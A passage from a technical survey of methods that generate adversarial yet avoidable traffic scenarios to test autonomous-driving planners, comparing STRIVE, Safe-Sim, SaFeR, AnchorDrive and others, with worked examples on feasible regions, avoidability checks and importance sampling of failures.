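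The prior term penalises latent lists that are improbable in normal traffic. Its weight γ(i) is 1 minus the car's total share of δ, so in the example it is 0.02 for the near car and 0.98 for the far one. The penalty therefore applies mostly to the bystanders and is almost switched off for the car that causes the crash. Rempe and colleagues chose this weighting because their training data contained no collisions, and with a large penalty they found it difficult to make any car collide. The attacker's plausibility depends instead on the vehicle equations, a decoder trained only on real driving, and a further term that discourages cars from leaving the road or hitting one another.

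An unavoidable crash does not help improve a planner, so the last stage checks whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the collision. It keeps the other cars on their new paths and searches the ego vehicle's latent variables for a likely path that avoids them all. If it finds none, the program discards the scenario. The test is generous because the search can use the attacker's entire future path, which no driver could know.

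Rempe and colleagues started with 1,200 eight-second recordings from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and kept fewer than 500 that looked likely to produce a useful crash. Against a simple rule-based planner, 27.4 percent of the optimised scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 1.2 percent before optimisation. The escape search found a way to avoid 86.8 percent of the collisions, so roughly one optimised scenario in four ended in an avoidable crash.

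To measure what the traffic model contributed, they also ran a search without it that adjusted a single attacker's accelerations directly. In both searches, the ego vehicle replayed its recorded path. Without the traffic model, attackers accelerated about twice as hard (2.00 against 0.98 metres per second squared) and hit the edge of the drivable area in 16.5 percent of scenarios, compared with 10.8 percent with it. The ego vehicle could have escaped 73.4 percent of the crashes, compared with 83.5 percent with the traffic model. The traffic model clearly helped, but its attackers still hit the edge of the drivable area too often to count as driving normally.

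### Why a search settles on one kind of crash

Gradient descent moves downhill from its starting point, so it tends to find the nearest crash. In STRIVE, the weights δ strengthen this tendency by favouring the car that is already closest.

Rempe and colleagues sorted their crashes into ten groups by the attacker's direction and heading at impact. Head-on collisions were the most frequent, which they think is because neither of the planners they attacked could swerve out of the way. One replayed a recording, and the other, a rule-based planner, could not change lanes. In most of the head-on scenarios, the rule-based planner crashed with every combination of settings they tried. This is useful to know about the planner, but engineers need only a handful of examples to learn it.

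*SAGA* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a gradient search over the attackers' accelerations and steering, without a learned traffic model. With a single attacker, the search caused a collision in 86 percent of scenarios, compared with 68 percent for the best search that did not use gradients. But 52 percent of the crashes were of one type out of ten, side collisions on curved roads. The next most common type, collisions at roundabout entrances, made up 8 percent. This may be partly because all the starting scenarios placed attackers near the ego vehicle's route at intersections.

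The theorem predicts the same outcome for any method that looks for the single most probable crash. In the invented example, merges account for 84 percent of collisions, but such a method would always return a merge.

### Guiding the removal of noise

With a diffusion model, a tester can push a trajectory towards danger while it is still taking shape. In 2024, Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues, in *Safe-Sim*, did this for closed-loop simulation. Write τₖ for a trajectory with k steps of noise left in it. At each step, the network estimates the clean trajectory τ̂₀ hidden in τₖ. Guidance then calculates a cost J for that estimate and shifts it in the direction that lowers the cost:

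new τ̂₀ = τ̂₀ − α · Σₖ · ∇J(τ̂₀).

Here α is the guidance strength, Σₖ is the variance of the noise at step k, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the noisy trajectory τₖ. The model combines the shifted estimate with τₖ, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats with k − 1.

Written so that lower is better, a collision cost and a map cost are

J_collision = Σ d(t),

J_map = Σ max(0, n(t) − m).

Both sums run over the time steps of the planned trajectory. Here d(t) is the distance between the attacker and the ego vehicle, n(t) is how far the attacker has strayed sideways from its intended route, and m is how far it can stray without penalty. Chang and colleagues add terms for closing speed and time-to-collision, and another that keeps the other cars from hitting each other.

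The aim is to sample from a distribution proportional to p(τ) × exp(−βJ(τ)), where p is the traffic model and β sets the strength of the steering. This has the same form as Bayes' theorem, with exp(−βJ(τ)) in place of the probability of a collision. The replacement is crude because the cost J favours crowding the ego vehicle as well as hitting it. A car that closes in quickly and then stays 2 metres behind the ego vehicle can have a lower summed distance than one that keeps well away until it hits.

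A cut-in shows how the steps work together. On a motorway, a car is driving slightly ahead of the ego vehicle in the lane to its left, and the tester has given the car a route into the ego vehicle's lane. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity the guidance acts directly on positions.

At the start, with 100 steps of noise left, the trajectory is just random numbers. The network also receives the map and the recent traffic, so its first estimate is roughly average driving, in which the car keeps driving in its lane. Suppose that at one moment in this estimate the car is 4 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and 3.5 metres to its left, a distance of 5.3 metres. The distance shrinks fastest if the car moves straight towards the ego vehicle. A shift of 0.3 metres in that direction moves the car 0.23 metres back and 0.20 metres to the right.

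Twenty centimetres is much less than a lane change. However, the next estimate starts from a trajectory that already drifts right, and in recorded traffic a car that drifts right for several moments is usually changing lanes. The network therefore fills in the rest of the manoeuvre, with a smooth move across the line and a small steering correction at the end. Over the following steps, the collision cost favours lane changes that finish closer to the ego vehicle. When little noise is left, guidance can only adjust details, such as how hard the car brakes after merging. If the path overshoots, the map cost pushes the car back towards the middle of its new lane. With a margin of 1 metre, it adds 0.6 for a moment when the car is 1.6 metres from the middle.

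The simulator carries out only the first half second of the result. Then the process starts again, because the ego vehicle may have braked in the meantime.

### What guidance achieved in Safe-Sim

Chang and colleagues trained their model on nuScenes and attacked the rule-based planner from STRIVE. The ego vehicle collided with the attacker in 43.2 percent of scenarios, compared with 36.4 percent for STRIVE and 18.2 percent for DiffScene, an earlier diffusion method that they re-implemented. The attacker left the road in 11.4 percent of scenarios, the same as with STRIVE and slightly more than with DiffScene (9.0 percent). Accelerations were closer to those in recorded driving than STRIVE's were, and each scenario took about a quarter as long to simulate. On nuPlan, a much larger dataset that the model had not trained on, the collision rate was 80 percent and the attacker's off-road rate was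 11.7 percent.

In a separate experiment, they removed the map cost, which discourages leaving the road, and the term that keeps other cars apart. The collision rate rose from 23.9 to 53.5 percent, but the attacker also left the road in 23.1 percent of scenarios, up from 13.8. The realism score, which compares accelerations and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) with recorded driving, was 0.58 in both cases. A car can drive smoothly across a pavement, so a good score does not rule out absurd behaviour.

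For more variety, Chang and colleagues sometimes start from a rough path instead of pure noise. A simple rule draws a path that leads to a chosen kind of crash. The program adds noise to this path, and the diffusion model then removes the noise. This more than tripled the variance of the collision point, from 1.62 to 5.44, although closing speeds varied less. The method is a good way to avoid repeating the same crash, but somebody has to think of each kind of crash first.

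They also describe unhelpful results, in which the attacker hit a bystander before reaching the ego vehicle or the ego vehicle was not at fault in the collision.

### One model as planner and attacker

The same diffusion model can drive the ego vehicle if the cost function favours safe driving instead of danger. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained a model on up to a million nuPlan scenarios and used it both to steer traffic towards collisions and to drive the ego vehicle.

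Their attacks use a separate penalty for each manoeuvre. For a cut-in, the penalty is the average squared distance between the attacker and the centre line of the ego vehicle's lane, and it starts to apply at a set distance from the ego vehicle. For braking, the penalty applies when the attacker gets further along the road than a steadily slowing car would. The map penalty covers the attacker's outline with circles and applies to any circle that reaches outside the drivable area.

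At junctions, the cost function is based on time-to-collision. The attacker aims at the position the ego vehicle will reach a few steps later, so that the two paths cross more naturally. Aiming at the ego vehicle's current position tends to cause abrupt crashes that the planner has no time to avoid.

According to Pal and colleagues, strong guidance can spoil a trajectory because the exact push for a half-noisy trajectory is too hard to calculate, and the usual approximation is reliable only when little noise is left. They therefore guide attackers mainly near the end of denoising, and use 20 denoising steps instead of 10 to allow more corrections. In a separate demonstration with the ego vehicle, a direct push towards a lower speed shortened the planned path as intended but also made it jittery, so they had to add noise and denoise it again.

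In the main test, an attacking car cut in and braked in 25 scenes picked by hand from a set of 1,118. Without the attacker, the ego vehicle was at fault for a collision in 4 percent of cases, whether the new model or an older diffusion planner was driving. With the attacker, the rate was 26 percent for the new model and 23 percent for the older one. Across 25 scenes, that is an increase from one crash to about six, and the two planners differ by less than one scene.

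The overall driving scores differ more. In these scenes, the new planner scored higher than the older one in ordinary traffic (84.7 against 80.5) but lower under attack (54.0 against 67.3). When cars cut in or braked, both planners relied entirely on braking and did not try to steer around them.

Pal and colleagues report that the attacker's speeds, accelerations and jerk stayed about as close to normal driving as in *Safe-Sim*. They do not report how often it left the road, a fault that this kind of score missed in *Safe-Sim*. Using the same model for the attacker and the planner also has a disadvantage. If a manoeuvre never occurs in nuPlan, the attacker will probably never attempt it and the planner has never learned to handle it, so the test will probably miss manoeuvres that the planner is likely to handle badly.

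*End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* also tests its model in both roles. The model takes a front camera image and outputs a path along with steering, throttle and brake commands. Collision seeking switches on only when the attacker is already near the ego vehicle. It raised collisions per kilometre from 5.68 to 20.77 against a rule-based planner. Even the lower rate is one collision every 176 metres, so the test routes were already very different from normal traffic.

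The same experiments also suggest that a traffic model cannot always keep its cars on the road without guidance. The cars spent 7.3 percent of the time off the road with no guidance, 3.5 percent with a map cost alone, and 1.3 percent when costs for speed and for avoiding collisions were added. These figures come from traffic that was not steered towards a collision, and cars that are steered that way may well leave the road more often.

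### Starting from the crash and working backwards

Guidance has to steer an ordinary trajectory towards a rare outcome, and rarer outcomes generally need stronger guidance. Some systems avoid this by choosing the outcome first. *Adv-BMT* (2025) picks a collision time and an impact angle at random, places an attacker to match, and predicts its motion backwards in time. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) also fixes the moment of impact and the positions of both vehicles, then samples the attacker's earlier path from a learned distribution of time-reversed driving.

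There is no need to steer the traffic towards a collision, because the crash is specified from the start. But someone still has to decide which impacts are plausible, and normal traffic may never lead to a crash at a randomly chosen angle. *Adv-BMT* uses a set of rules to reject physically implausible results, then simulates the bystanders again so that they react to the attacker.

Working backwards also requires knowing where the ego vehicle will be at impact. If the driving system under test brakes when the attacker appears, the vehicle will not be there, and the crash may never happen. A guided attacker that replans every half second can adapt to the braking.

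### Language models that plan the crash

A sequence of events, such as a lorry overtaking, pulling back in too early and then slowing down for its exit, is hard to express as a cost function. *AnchorDrive* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to plan the events and a diffusion model to make the motion realistic.

The language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives an instruction in plain language, the positions and speeds of the cars, and a picture of the road. It drives both the attacker and the ego vehicle in steps of 0.4 seconds by choosing an acceleration for every video frame. A language model also reviews each step before the simulator carries it out. If the step does not bring the crash closer or breaks a rule, the driving model must replan it.

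The resulting scenario usually follows the instruction, but the motion is unnatural, with sudden jumps in speed and acceleration. So the language model picks out up to ten anchors for each car, which are positions that the car should reach at particular times. The diffusion model then generates new trajectories for all the cars, with guidance from the cost

J_anchor = Σ ‖p(tᵢ) − pᵢ‖²,

where pᵢ is an anchor and p(tᵢ) is the car's position at the time of that anchor. Two more costs keep cars on the road and prevent collisions other than the intended one.

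Jiang and colleagues give the coordinates of one cut-in. The attacker begins 8 metres ahead of the ego vehicle in the next lane. Its anchors put it about halfway across after 0.8 seconds and in the ego vehicle's lane after 1.6 seconds, with a lead of 10 metres. It then slows, and 4.5 seconds after the start its lead is only 5 metres, about the length of a car. In the language model's original version, the attacker did not straighten up in time and slightly crossed a boundary. The anchors do not have to lie exactly on the original path, so the diffusion model could correct the mistake.

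They trained and tested the system on highD, a dataset of 16.5 hours of motorway traffic recorded by drones. They compared it with their own versions of two earlier methods: LLMScenario, in which a language model rewrites recorded trajectories, and LD-Scene, in which a language model writes the cost function for a diffusion model. The last column of the table shows how far speeds and accelerations are from those in recorded driving, and lower is better.

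| Method | Intended collision | Ego vehicle or attacker off the road | Either one hits a bystander | Follows the instruction | Distance from recorded driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMScenario | 83% | 14% | 23% | 78% | 7.64 |
| LD-Scene | 69% | 6% | 2% | 55% | 0.72 |
| AnchorDrive, language model only | 91% | 5% | 6% | 85% | 2.43 |
| AnchorDrive, complete | 86% | 2% | 0% | 81% | 1.15 |

The diffusion stage removed a few of the intended collisions but made the remaining scenarios much cleaner. LD-Scene produced the most natural motion, but its scenarios matched the instruction only slightly more than half the time. This supports the view that a cost function is a poor way to specify a sequence of events.

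No driving system was under test, though, so the 86 percent is not a failure rate. The language model also drives the ego vehicle into the crash, and the ego vehicle has its own anchors. In the printed cut-in example, the ego vehicle holds a steady 25 metres per second while the car in front slows down for almost three seconds. Any planner that noticed the car would probably have braked. To find real failures, a tester would have to let a planner drive the ego vehicle and count the crashes that remain. The method is also slow, and Jiang and colleagues have yet to try it on city streets with pedestrians, cyclists and crossing traffic.

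### The same attack on different planners

Because the collision factor depends on the driving system, a generator's collision rate varies with the system it is tested against. Chang and colleagues used *Safe-Sim* to attack five planners. The ego vehicle hit the attacker in 16.4 percent of scenarios with BITS, a planner that combines learned goals with learned driving behaviour, and in 49.3 percent with the Intelligent Driver Model. The latter mainly tracks cars in or near its own lane, so it may not detect an attacker that comes from the side. The rate was 26.9 percent with PDM-Closed, which won a 2023 nuPlan planning competition.

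Some of these crashes had little to do with the attack. With four of the five planners, the ego vehicle collided with other cars more often than with the attacker. For PDM-Closed, the collision rates were 50.7 percent with other cars and 26.9 percent with the attacker. Chang and colleagues do not compare these results with runs without guidance, so it is hard to tell how many of the collisions the steering caused.

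The choice of scenes and settings also affects the collision rate. STRIVE caused collisions in 27.4 percent of scenarios in the experiments of Rempe and colleagues, and in 36.4 percent when Chang and colleagues ran it against the same type of planner. *Safe-Sim* caused collisions in 43.2 percent of scenarios against this planner in one experiment and 34.3 percent in another. Differences of ten percentage points between papers therefore mean very little unless the methods were tested against the same planner in the same scenes.

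The planner also affects which crashes turn up. In the STRIVE experiments, attackers could easily cut off an ego vehicle that replayed a recording, while the rule-based planner reacted in time to avoid many such crashes. The crashes that remain help engineers find the particular planner's weaknesses, but fixing them can have side effects. Rempe and colleagues tuned the rule-based planner's settings on a mixture of generated crashes and ordinary traffic. Its collision rate fell from 68.6 to 51.4 percent in generated scenarios not used for the tuning, but rose from 4.6 to 6.0 percent in ordinary traffic. They then added a second set of settings for emergencies and a small learned program to decide when to use them. This returned the rate in ordinary traffic to 4.6 percent and kept most of the improvement in generated scenarios, where the rate was 54.3 percent.

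## Keeping generated traffic plausible and its crashes avoidable

A generator can reach a very high collision rate by producing crashes that no driver could avoid. *Adv-BMT*, which works backwards from a chosen impact, reports a 100 percent collision rate on 500 Waymo recordings, compared with 47 to 58 percent for three earlier methods. Its filters reject attackers that barely move or that turn too sharply, but they do not check whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash. If it could not, even a perfect driving system would have crashed, so engineers learn nothing from the crash about how well the system avoids collisions.

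### Crashes with no way out

In 2021, Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, pointed out that driving software needs time to detect a threat and choose a response, and that the car then needs time to move. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at speed v when a slower car merges ahead of it at a steady speed u. If the ego vehicle brakes immediately with deceleration a, the gap still shrinks by

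(v − u)² / (2a)

before the speeds match. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AuthSim*, call this the danger distance. At 20 and 10 metres per second, with braking at 8 metres per second squared, it is 6.25 metres. A reaction time of half a second adds another 5 metres. A car that merges 5 metres ahead will therefore cause a crash however well the ego vehicle brakes, while one that merges 15 metres ahead tests whether it brakes in time. Yang and colleagues train attackers to spend their time just outside the danger distance.

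*ReGentS* (Yin, Khayatan and colleagues, 2024) describes another common bad test, in which a car hits the ego vehicle from behind in dense traffic. Searches that minimise the distance between two cars produce many such crashes, because they steer an attacker that starts behind the ego vehicle into line with it. *ReGentS* uses rules to avoid these attackers. But a rule based on the type of crash can also exclude good tests. In one example from Ghodsi and colleagues, two cars accelerate towards the ego vehicle from behind, and a prompt lane change avoids both.

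Regulators also distinguish between crashes that a driver can and cannot prevent. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". According to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), the regulation uses a simulation of a skilled and attentive human driver to determine which collisions are preventable. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes ways to measure both properties. A traffic model can help assess whether a generated collision is reasonably foreseeable, but checking whether it is preventable requires a separate test.

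### The feasible region

The feasible region is the set of situations from which some combination of braking and steering can still avoid a crash. In the merging example, if the ego vehicle can only brake, the edge of the region is at 6.25 metres.

To write this in symbols, let s be the current situation and let h(s) record whether the cars are too close:

h(s) = −1 if the gap between them is more than 0.3 metres, and 16 otherwise.

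Then define

V(s) = min over π of [ max over t of h(sₜ) ],

where π is a way of driving the ego vehicle and sₜ is the situation that it leads to at time t. The maximum finds the worst moment of each drive, and the minimum finds the drive whose worst moment is least bad. The feasible region is the set of all s with V(s) ≤ 0. Computed exactly, V would be −1 wherever an escape exists and 16 everywhere else.

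Nobody can try every way of driving in every traffic situation, so *FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to estimate V from simulated driving. Attackers that use this estimate mostly produce near misses. At one town's intersections in the CARLA simulator, they caused a collision in 5 percent of runs, compared with 37.5 percent for attackers trained without it, and their collisions were less severe.

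### How SaFeR chooses a move

SaFeR, the method of Cui and colleagues, combines the feasible region with a traffic model. The model is a next-token transformer in which each token is an acceleration between −5 and 5 metres per second squared, paired with a yaw rate (how fast the car turns) between −1.5 and 1.5 radians per second. Each range has 63 values, so there are 63 × 63 = 3,969 possible actions. Twice a second, the program chooses one for the attacker:

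1. The traffic model gives every action a probability, and the program keeps the 20 most probable.
2. For each of these, it calculates where the attacker would be next, and the value network estimates V for the resulting situation.
3. It scores each action and chooses the one with the lowest score.

If d is the distance between the cars after the action, then

score = d if V ≤ 0,

score = V + 50 if V > 0.

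Here is one choice with invented numbers:

| Action | Distance d | Value V | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 4 | 4 + 50 = 54 |
| B | 2.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| C | 6.0 | −1 | 6.0 |

The program chooses B. Action A would bring the cars closer, but the network estimates that it would make a crash unavoidable. The penalty of 50 is needed because V and d are on different scales. Without it, A would score 4 and beat C, even though C leaves the ego vehicle a way out. If all 20 actions have a positive V, the program chooses the one with the lowest V, which should bring the ego vehicle closest to being able to escape again.

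Cui and colleagues start from Bayes' theorem, but their finished method uses probability only to shortlist actions. Within the shortlist, the twentieth most probable action counts as much as the first.

### Collision rates and solution rates

Cui and colleagues tested SaFeR in two stages on 1,000 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and 1,000 from nuPlan. In the first stage, the ego vehicle replays its recorded path, and the collision rate is the share of runs in which it crashes. In the second, a learned planner called DiffusionPlanner drives the ego vehicle and can react. They used this stage to measure the solution rate, the share of generated scenarios in which a competent driver or planner could still avoid the crash. They ran the same test on four earlier methods.

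| Method | Collision rate, Waymo | Solution rate, Waymo | Collision rate, nuPlan | Solution rate, nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReGentS | 73.3% | 51.0% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% | 59.0% | 69.1% |
| Safe-Sim | 61.6% | 54.9% | 74.9% | 61.5% |
| Adv-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% | 87.7% | 31.0% |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% | 75.7% | 80.1% |

Adv-BMT had the highest collision rates and by far the lowest solution rates. Cui and colleagues conclude that most of its collisions were unavoidable. ReGentS did only moderately well despite its rules against rear-end crashes.

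Neither rate means much alone, because a method could reach a perfect solution rate with attackers that do nothing, or a perfect collision rate with unavoidable crashes. Testers want scenarios that cause a crash under replay but let a good planner avoid it. Cui and colleagues do not report the share of scenarios that meet both conditions, but the two rates set bounds on it. On the Waymo scenarios, the share is at least 76.1 + 86.5 − 100 = 62.6 percent for SaFeR and at most 32.4 percent for Adv-BMT, so SaFeR's share is at least 1.9 times as large.

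The feasible region accounts for most of this advantage. When Cui and colleagues removed it, the collision rate on the Waymo scenarios rose from 76.1 to 82.7 percent, but the solution rate fell from 86.5 to 52.7 percent, about the same as for ReGentS and Safe-Sim. With the feasible region, SaFeR therefore produces slightly fewer collisions, but many more of them are avoidable.

To find failures of a new driving system, a tester would still need a third run with that system driving, and would look for scenarios in which it crashes but DiffusionPlanner does not.

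### Danger against realism

The number of actions the program keeps sets the balance between danger and realism. Cui and colleagues tried four settings on the Waymo scenarios. The last two columns show how much the attacker's speeds and accelerations differ from those in recorded driving, and lower is better.

| Actions kept | Collision rate | Solution rate | Distance in speed | Distance in acceleration |
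|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 | 0.471 |
| 20 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 | 0.499 |
| 50 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 | 0.630 |
| 100 | 80.5% | 80.1% | 0.517 | 0.796 |

Twenty actions is clearly the best of the four settings, and it also worked well on nuPlan. With 10 the attacker is nearly harmless, and with 50 its speeds no longer resemble normal driving. The sharp change between 10 and 20 suggests that the best number could differ for another traffic model or a finer grid of actions.

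One reason may be that the most probable actions are often nearly identical. Neighbouring accelerations on the grid differ by 0.16 metres per second squared. If the 20 kept actions form a block of five accelerations by four yaw rates, the hardest braking is only 0.65 metres per second squared stronger than the gentlest.

This excludes single bizarre acts, such as a driver fainting or stamping on the brake on an empty motorway, because they will almost certainly not be among the 20 most probable actions. A rare scenario must therefore come from a sequence of fairly ordinary moves. Eight seconds of driving contain 16 choices. If every chosen action is five times less probable than the most probable one, the whole sequence is 5¹⁶, or about 150 billion, times less probable than a sequence of the most probable actions.

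Such an attacker might drift slightly towards the ego vehicle at every opportunity and never correct itself. Each move is normal, but the complete path may be one no driver would take. The comparison of speeds and accelerations would probably miss this, because it leaves out their order. Cui and colleagues write that the cut guarantees realistic actions, but the scenario as a whole may still be unrealistic.

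Keeping a fixed number of actions also excludes more normal behaviour in some places than in others. On a straight, empty road, five actions might cover nearly everything drivers do, so keeping 20 would include some very improbable ones. At a busy junction, 20 might leave out many things that drivers do every day.

### How far to trust the learned boundary

By definition, a situation is in the feasible region if it has at least one escape, but the value network's estimate is stricter. During training, a second network estimates the outcome of each recorded action, and the value network fits a weighted average of these outcomes. With the settings of Cui and colleagues, an error counts four times as much when the estimate of V is too high as when it is too low. This moves V towards the best outcome, but not all the way.

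Suppose that in some situation, a share p of the recorded actions leads to safety (an outcome of −1) and the rest lead to a crash (16). The fitted value is then zero or lower only if

0.8 × p × 1 ≥ 0.2 × (1 − p) × 16,

which means that p must be at least 0.8. An ideal network would therefore mark the situation as a certain crash even if three quarters of the recorded actions escaped. If h were 4 instead of 16 when the cars are too close, half would be enough, although this change makes no difference to the exact definition. The hardest avoidable crashes, in which only a few actions work, are the ones that this estimate is most likely to discard.

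Cui and colleagues chose the values 16 and 0.3 metres to keep the network's average output near zero, following a rule of thumb from earlier work. Chen and colleagues used a similar procedure and acknowledge that their learned region was unstable under different settings, which they attribute mainly to limited data.

The estimate can also treat unavoidable crashes as avoidable. In SaFeR, h measures only the distance between the ego vehicle and the one attacker, so a swerve onto the pavement or into a third car counts as an escape. Chen and colleagues define h by the distance to the nearest surrounding vehicle, but they also leave out the map. Some of their attackers crossed a solid yellow line, and one reversed towards the ego vehicle for a second attempt. *RiskStage* (2026) applies a stricter test, keeping a crash only if the ego vehicle could have avoided all the traffic while staying on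 the road.

The solution rate is only a lower limit on the share of avoidable scenarios. A crash was avoidable if DiffusionPlanner gets through the scenario, but a better planner might also escape some of the scenarios where it fails. Some of Adv-BMT's "unavoidable" crashes may therefore only have been too hard for this planner. DiffusionPlanner also drove the ego vehicle in 100,000 of the 300,000 interactions used to train SaFeR's value network. This probably favours SaFeR in the comparison, because the network learned what can be escaped partly from the same planner that is later used to measure the solution rate.

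A tester looking for DiffusionPlanner's own weaknesses could not use this solution rate, because every crash would count as unsolvable and the tester would discard the failures the test was meant to find.

### Searching for an escape directly

A program can instead look for an escape path without relying on a particular planner. At each half-second step, Ghodsi and colleagues calculate every position the ego vehicle could reach within its steering and braking limits, on a grid with half-metre spacing, and remove those that are off the road or inside another vehicle. The number of paths left at the end shows how difficult the scenario is, not only whether an escape exists. They found that an ideal system could have avoided more than 90 percent of their generated crashes by acting about two seconds before impact.

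If no path avoids the crash, the program tries again from half a second earlier. Whether a crash counts as avoidable therefore depends on when the test starts. For example, a car driving past parked vans at 50 kilometres per hour cannot stop for a child who steps out 5 metres ahead, but it could have driven past more slowly. The crash would count as unavoidable in a test that starts when the child appears, but as the driving system's fault in one that starts five seconds earlier.

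Simpler checks are quicker but prove less. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a crash as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the ego vehicle had 5 metres of free space to the side or enough clear road to stop. Under the paper's assumptions, a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 18.8 metres to stop. The paper describes the result as weak evidence of a correctable flaw in the driving system.

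Any search that uses the attacker's complete path, as STRIVE's does, lets the ego vehicle start to move aside before the attacker has done anything unusual. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, found this early reaction in all 500 outputs of an earlier diffusion model that generates all vehicles together.

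They therefore make the ego vehicle keep to its original path until 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes visible. When the car in front brakes, for example, the attack becomes visible once that car has decelerated at more than 2 metres per second squared for 0.4 seconds. A scenario is avoidable if, from the end of the delay, the ego vehicle has a path that stays on the road and avoids all collisions except being hit from behind by another car. This search still uses the attacker's future path, so they ran a second check in which the ego vehicle just braked in its lane after the delay. Braking avoided the crash in all 284 of their valid scenarios.

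But these scenarios were very easy. When the car in front braked, avoiding a crash typically took only very light braking, at 0.5 metres per second squared. Zeng and colleagues then set a minimum difficulty. At the highest setting, the typical deceleration needed rose to 2 metres per second squared. The number of valid scenarios from 100 attempts fell from 73 to 64, but 33 of the 64 needed at least that much braking, compared with one of the 73. Gaining 32 harder scenarios is worth having nine fewer valid ones. The share of avoidable crashes is therefore a poor measure of quality unless the tester also reports how difficult they are to avoid.

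### Which driver sets the standard

A human driver may not be able to avoid every crash that a car could avoid. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that UN Regulation 157 provides two driver models for deciding which crashes are preventable in three types of motorway event. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* shows that the results depend on which driver model a tester chooses. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* leaves open whether its own model represents a skilled driver well enough.

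UN rules from June 2026 require automated systems to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News (2026). A crash that only a computer could avoid might not count against a system under this standard. Such a crash is still worth keeping as a test, because faster reactions are one of the main advantages a self-driving car could have.

Unavoidable crashes can also be useful if the tester measures harm. Suppose a lorry stops across the road 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second, with no room to swerve. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop, so it will hit the lorry. If it brakes at once, it hits at 8.9 metres per second, with one fifth of its original kinetic energy. If it brakes half a second later, it hits at 15.5 metres per second, with three fifths of that energy.

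A filter based on the feasible region would discard both collisions, but the passengers are much more likely to survive the first. A UN regulation on driver assistance (UNECE, 2024) lists reducing the severity of crashes alongside avoiding them. Testers can keep unavoidable crashes in a separate set and score them by impact speed, as long as they do not count them as failures to avoid a collision.

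## Sampling failures in proportion to their probability

Steering traffic towards a collision finds the crashes that score highest, which may not be the most likely ones. An engineer who has time to fix only one fault needs to know which fault causes the most crashes. In the invented example of a car in the next lane, a sample of 100 collisions drawn in proportion to their probability would contain about 84 merges, 8 swerves and 8 collisions where the other car stayed in its lane.

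Such a sample comes from the failure distribution, which is the distribution of normal conditions restricted to the cases that end in failure. If p(x) is the density of x under normal conditions, the failure distribution is

p*(x) = p(x) / P(failure) if x leads to a failure,

p*(x) = 0 otherwise.

Dividing by P(failure), the overall probability of failing, makes the density add up to 1 without changing the proportions. If one failing case is ten times as likely as another in normal conditions, it therefore turns up ten times as often in the sample.

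In most of this research, x is a disturbance rather than a whole scenario. The tester fixes the road layout and often the starting positions, and x is a list of random numbers that the simulator adds during the run. For example, x might contain the error in the ego vehicle's measurement of another car's position at every time step. Testers usually assume that the disturbances are Gaussian, which makes p(x) easy to calculate.

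The obvious way to sample from p* is to simulate random disturbances and keep the ones that cause a failure. This gives exactly the right proportions, but it takes too many runs when failures are rare.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution q, in which failures are common, and then corrects for the change. Each failure counts with the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x),

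and after N runs the estimated failure probability is

P(failure) ≈ (1/N) × the sum of w(x) over the runs that failed.

If q produces some failure 1,000 times as often as normal conditions do, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose that a driving system fails whenever one sensor error exceeds 4 standard deviations, which happens with a probability of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. With random sampling, a tester needs about 3 million runs to estimate this probability to within 20 percent at 95 percent confidence. If the tester centres the sampling distribution q on 4 instead of 0, half of all runs fail, and a failure at exactly 4 has a weight of e⁻⁸, or about 0.00034. About 430 runs then give the same precision.

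Now suppose the system also fails when the error is below −4. The true probability doubles, but q almost never produces such an error. The tester gets the same estimate as before, which is now half the true value, and the margin of error looks just as small. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) warns that rare failures can lead to dangerous underestimates that are extremely hard to detect.

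The ideal q is the failure distribution, p*. Every run would then fail with a weight of exactly P(failure), so a single run would give the right answer. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* points out that this is impossible in practice because the tester would already have to know P(failure). But the closer q is to p*, the fewer runs the estimate needs and the more representative the failures are.

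### Cross-entropy, stress testing and bridges

The cross-entropy method starts with a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians with adjustable means. It draws samples, keeps the most dangerous 1 to 20 percent, moves the distribution towards them, and repeats. At each update it weights the samples by p(x)/q(x), so that probable failures count for more. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing* applied it to a simulated stretch of Californian motorway, with five other cars driven by neural networks trained on recorded traffic. The method learned to box in the ego vehicle and to make the cars behind it 20 percent faster, and it produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as random sampling. Its main weakness is that the family is too simple to fit failures that lie in two separate regions, because a single Gaussian has to miss one region or spread over the safe cases in between.

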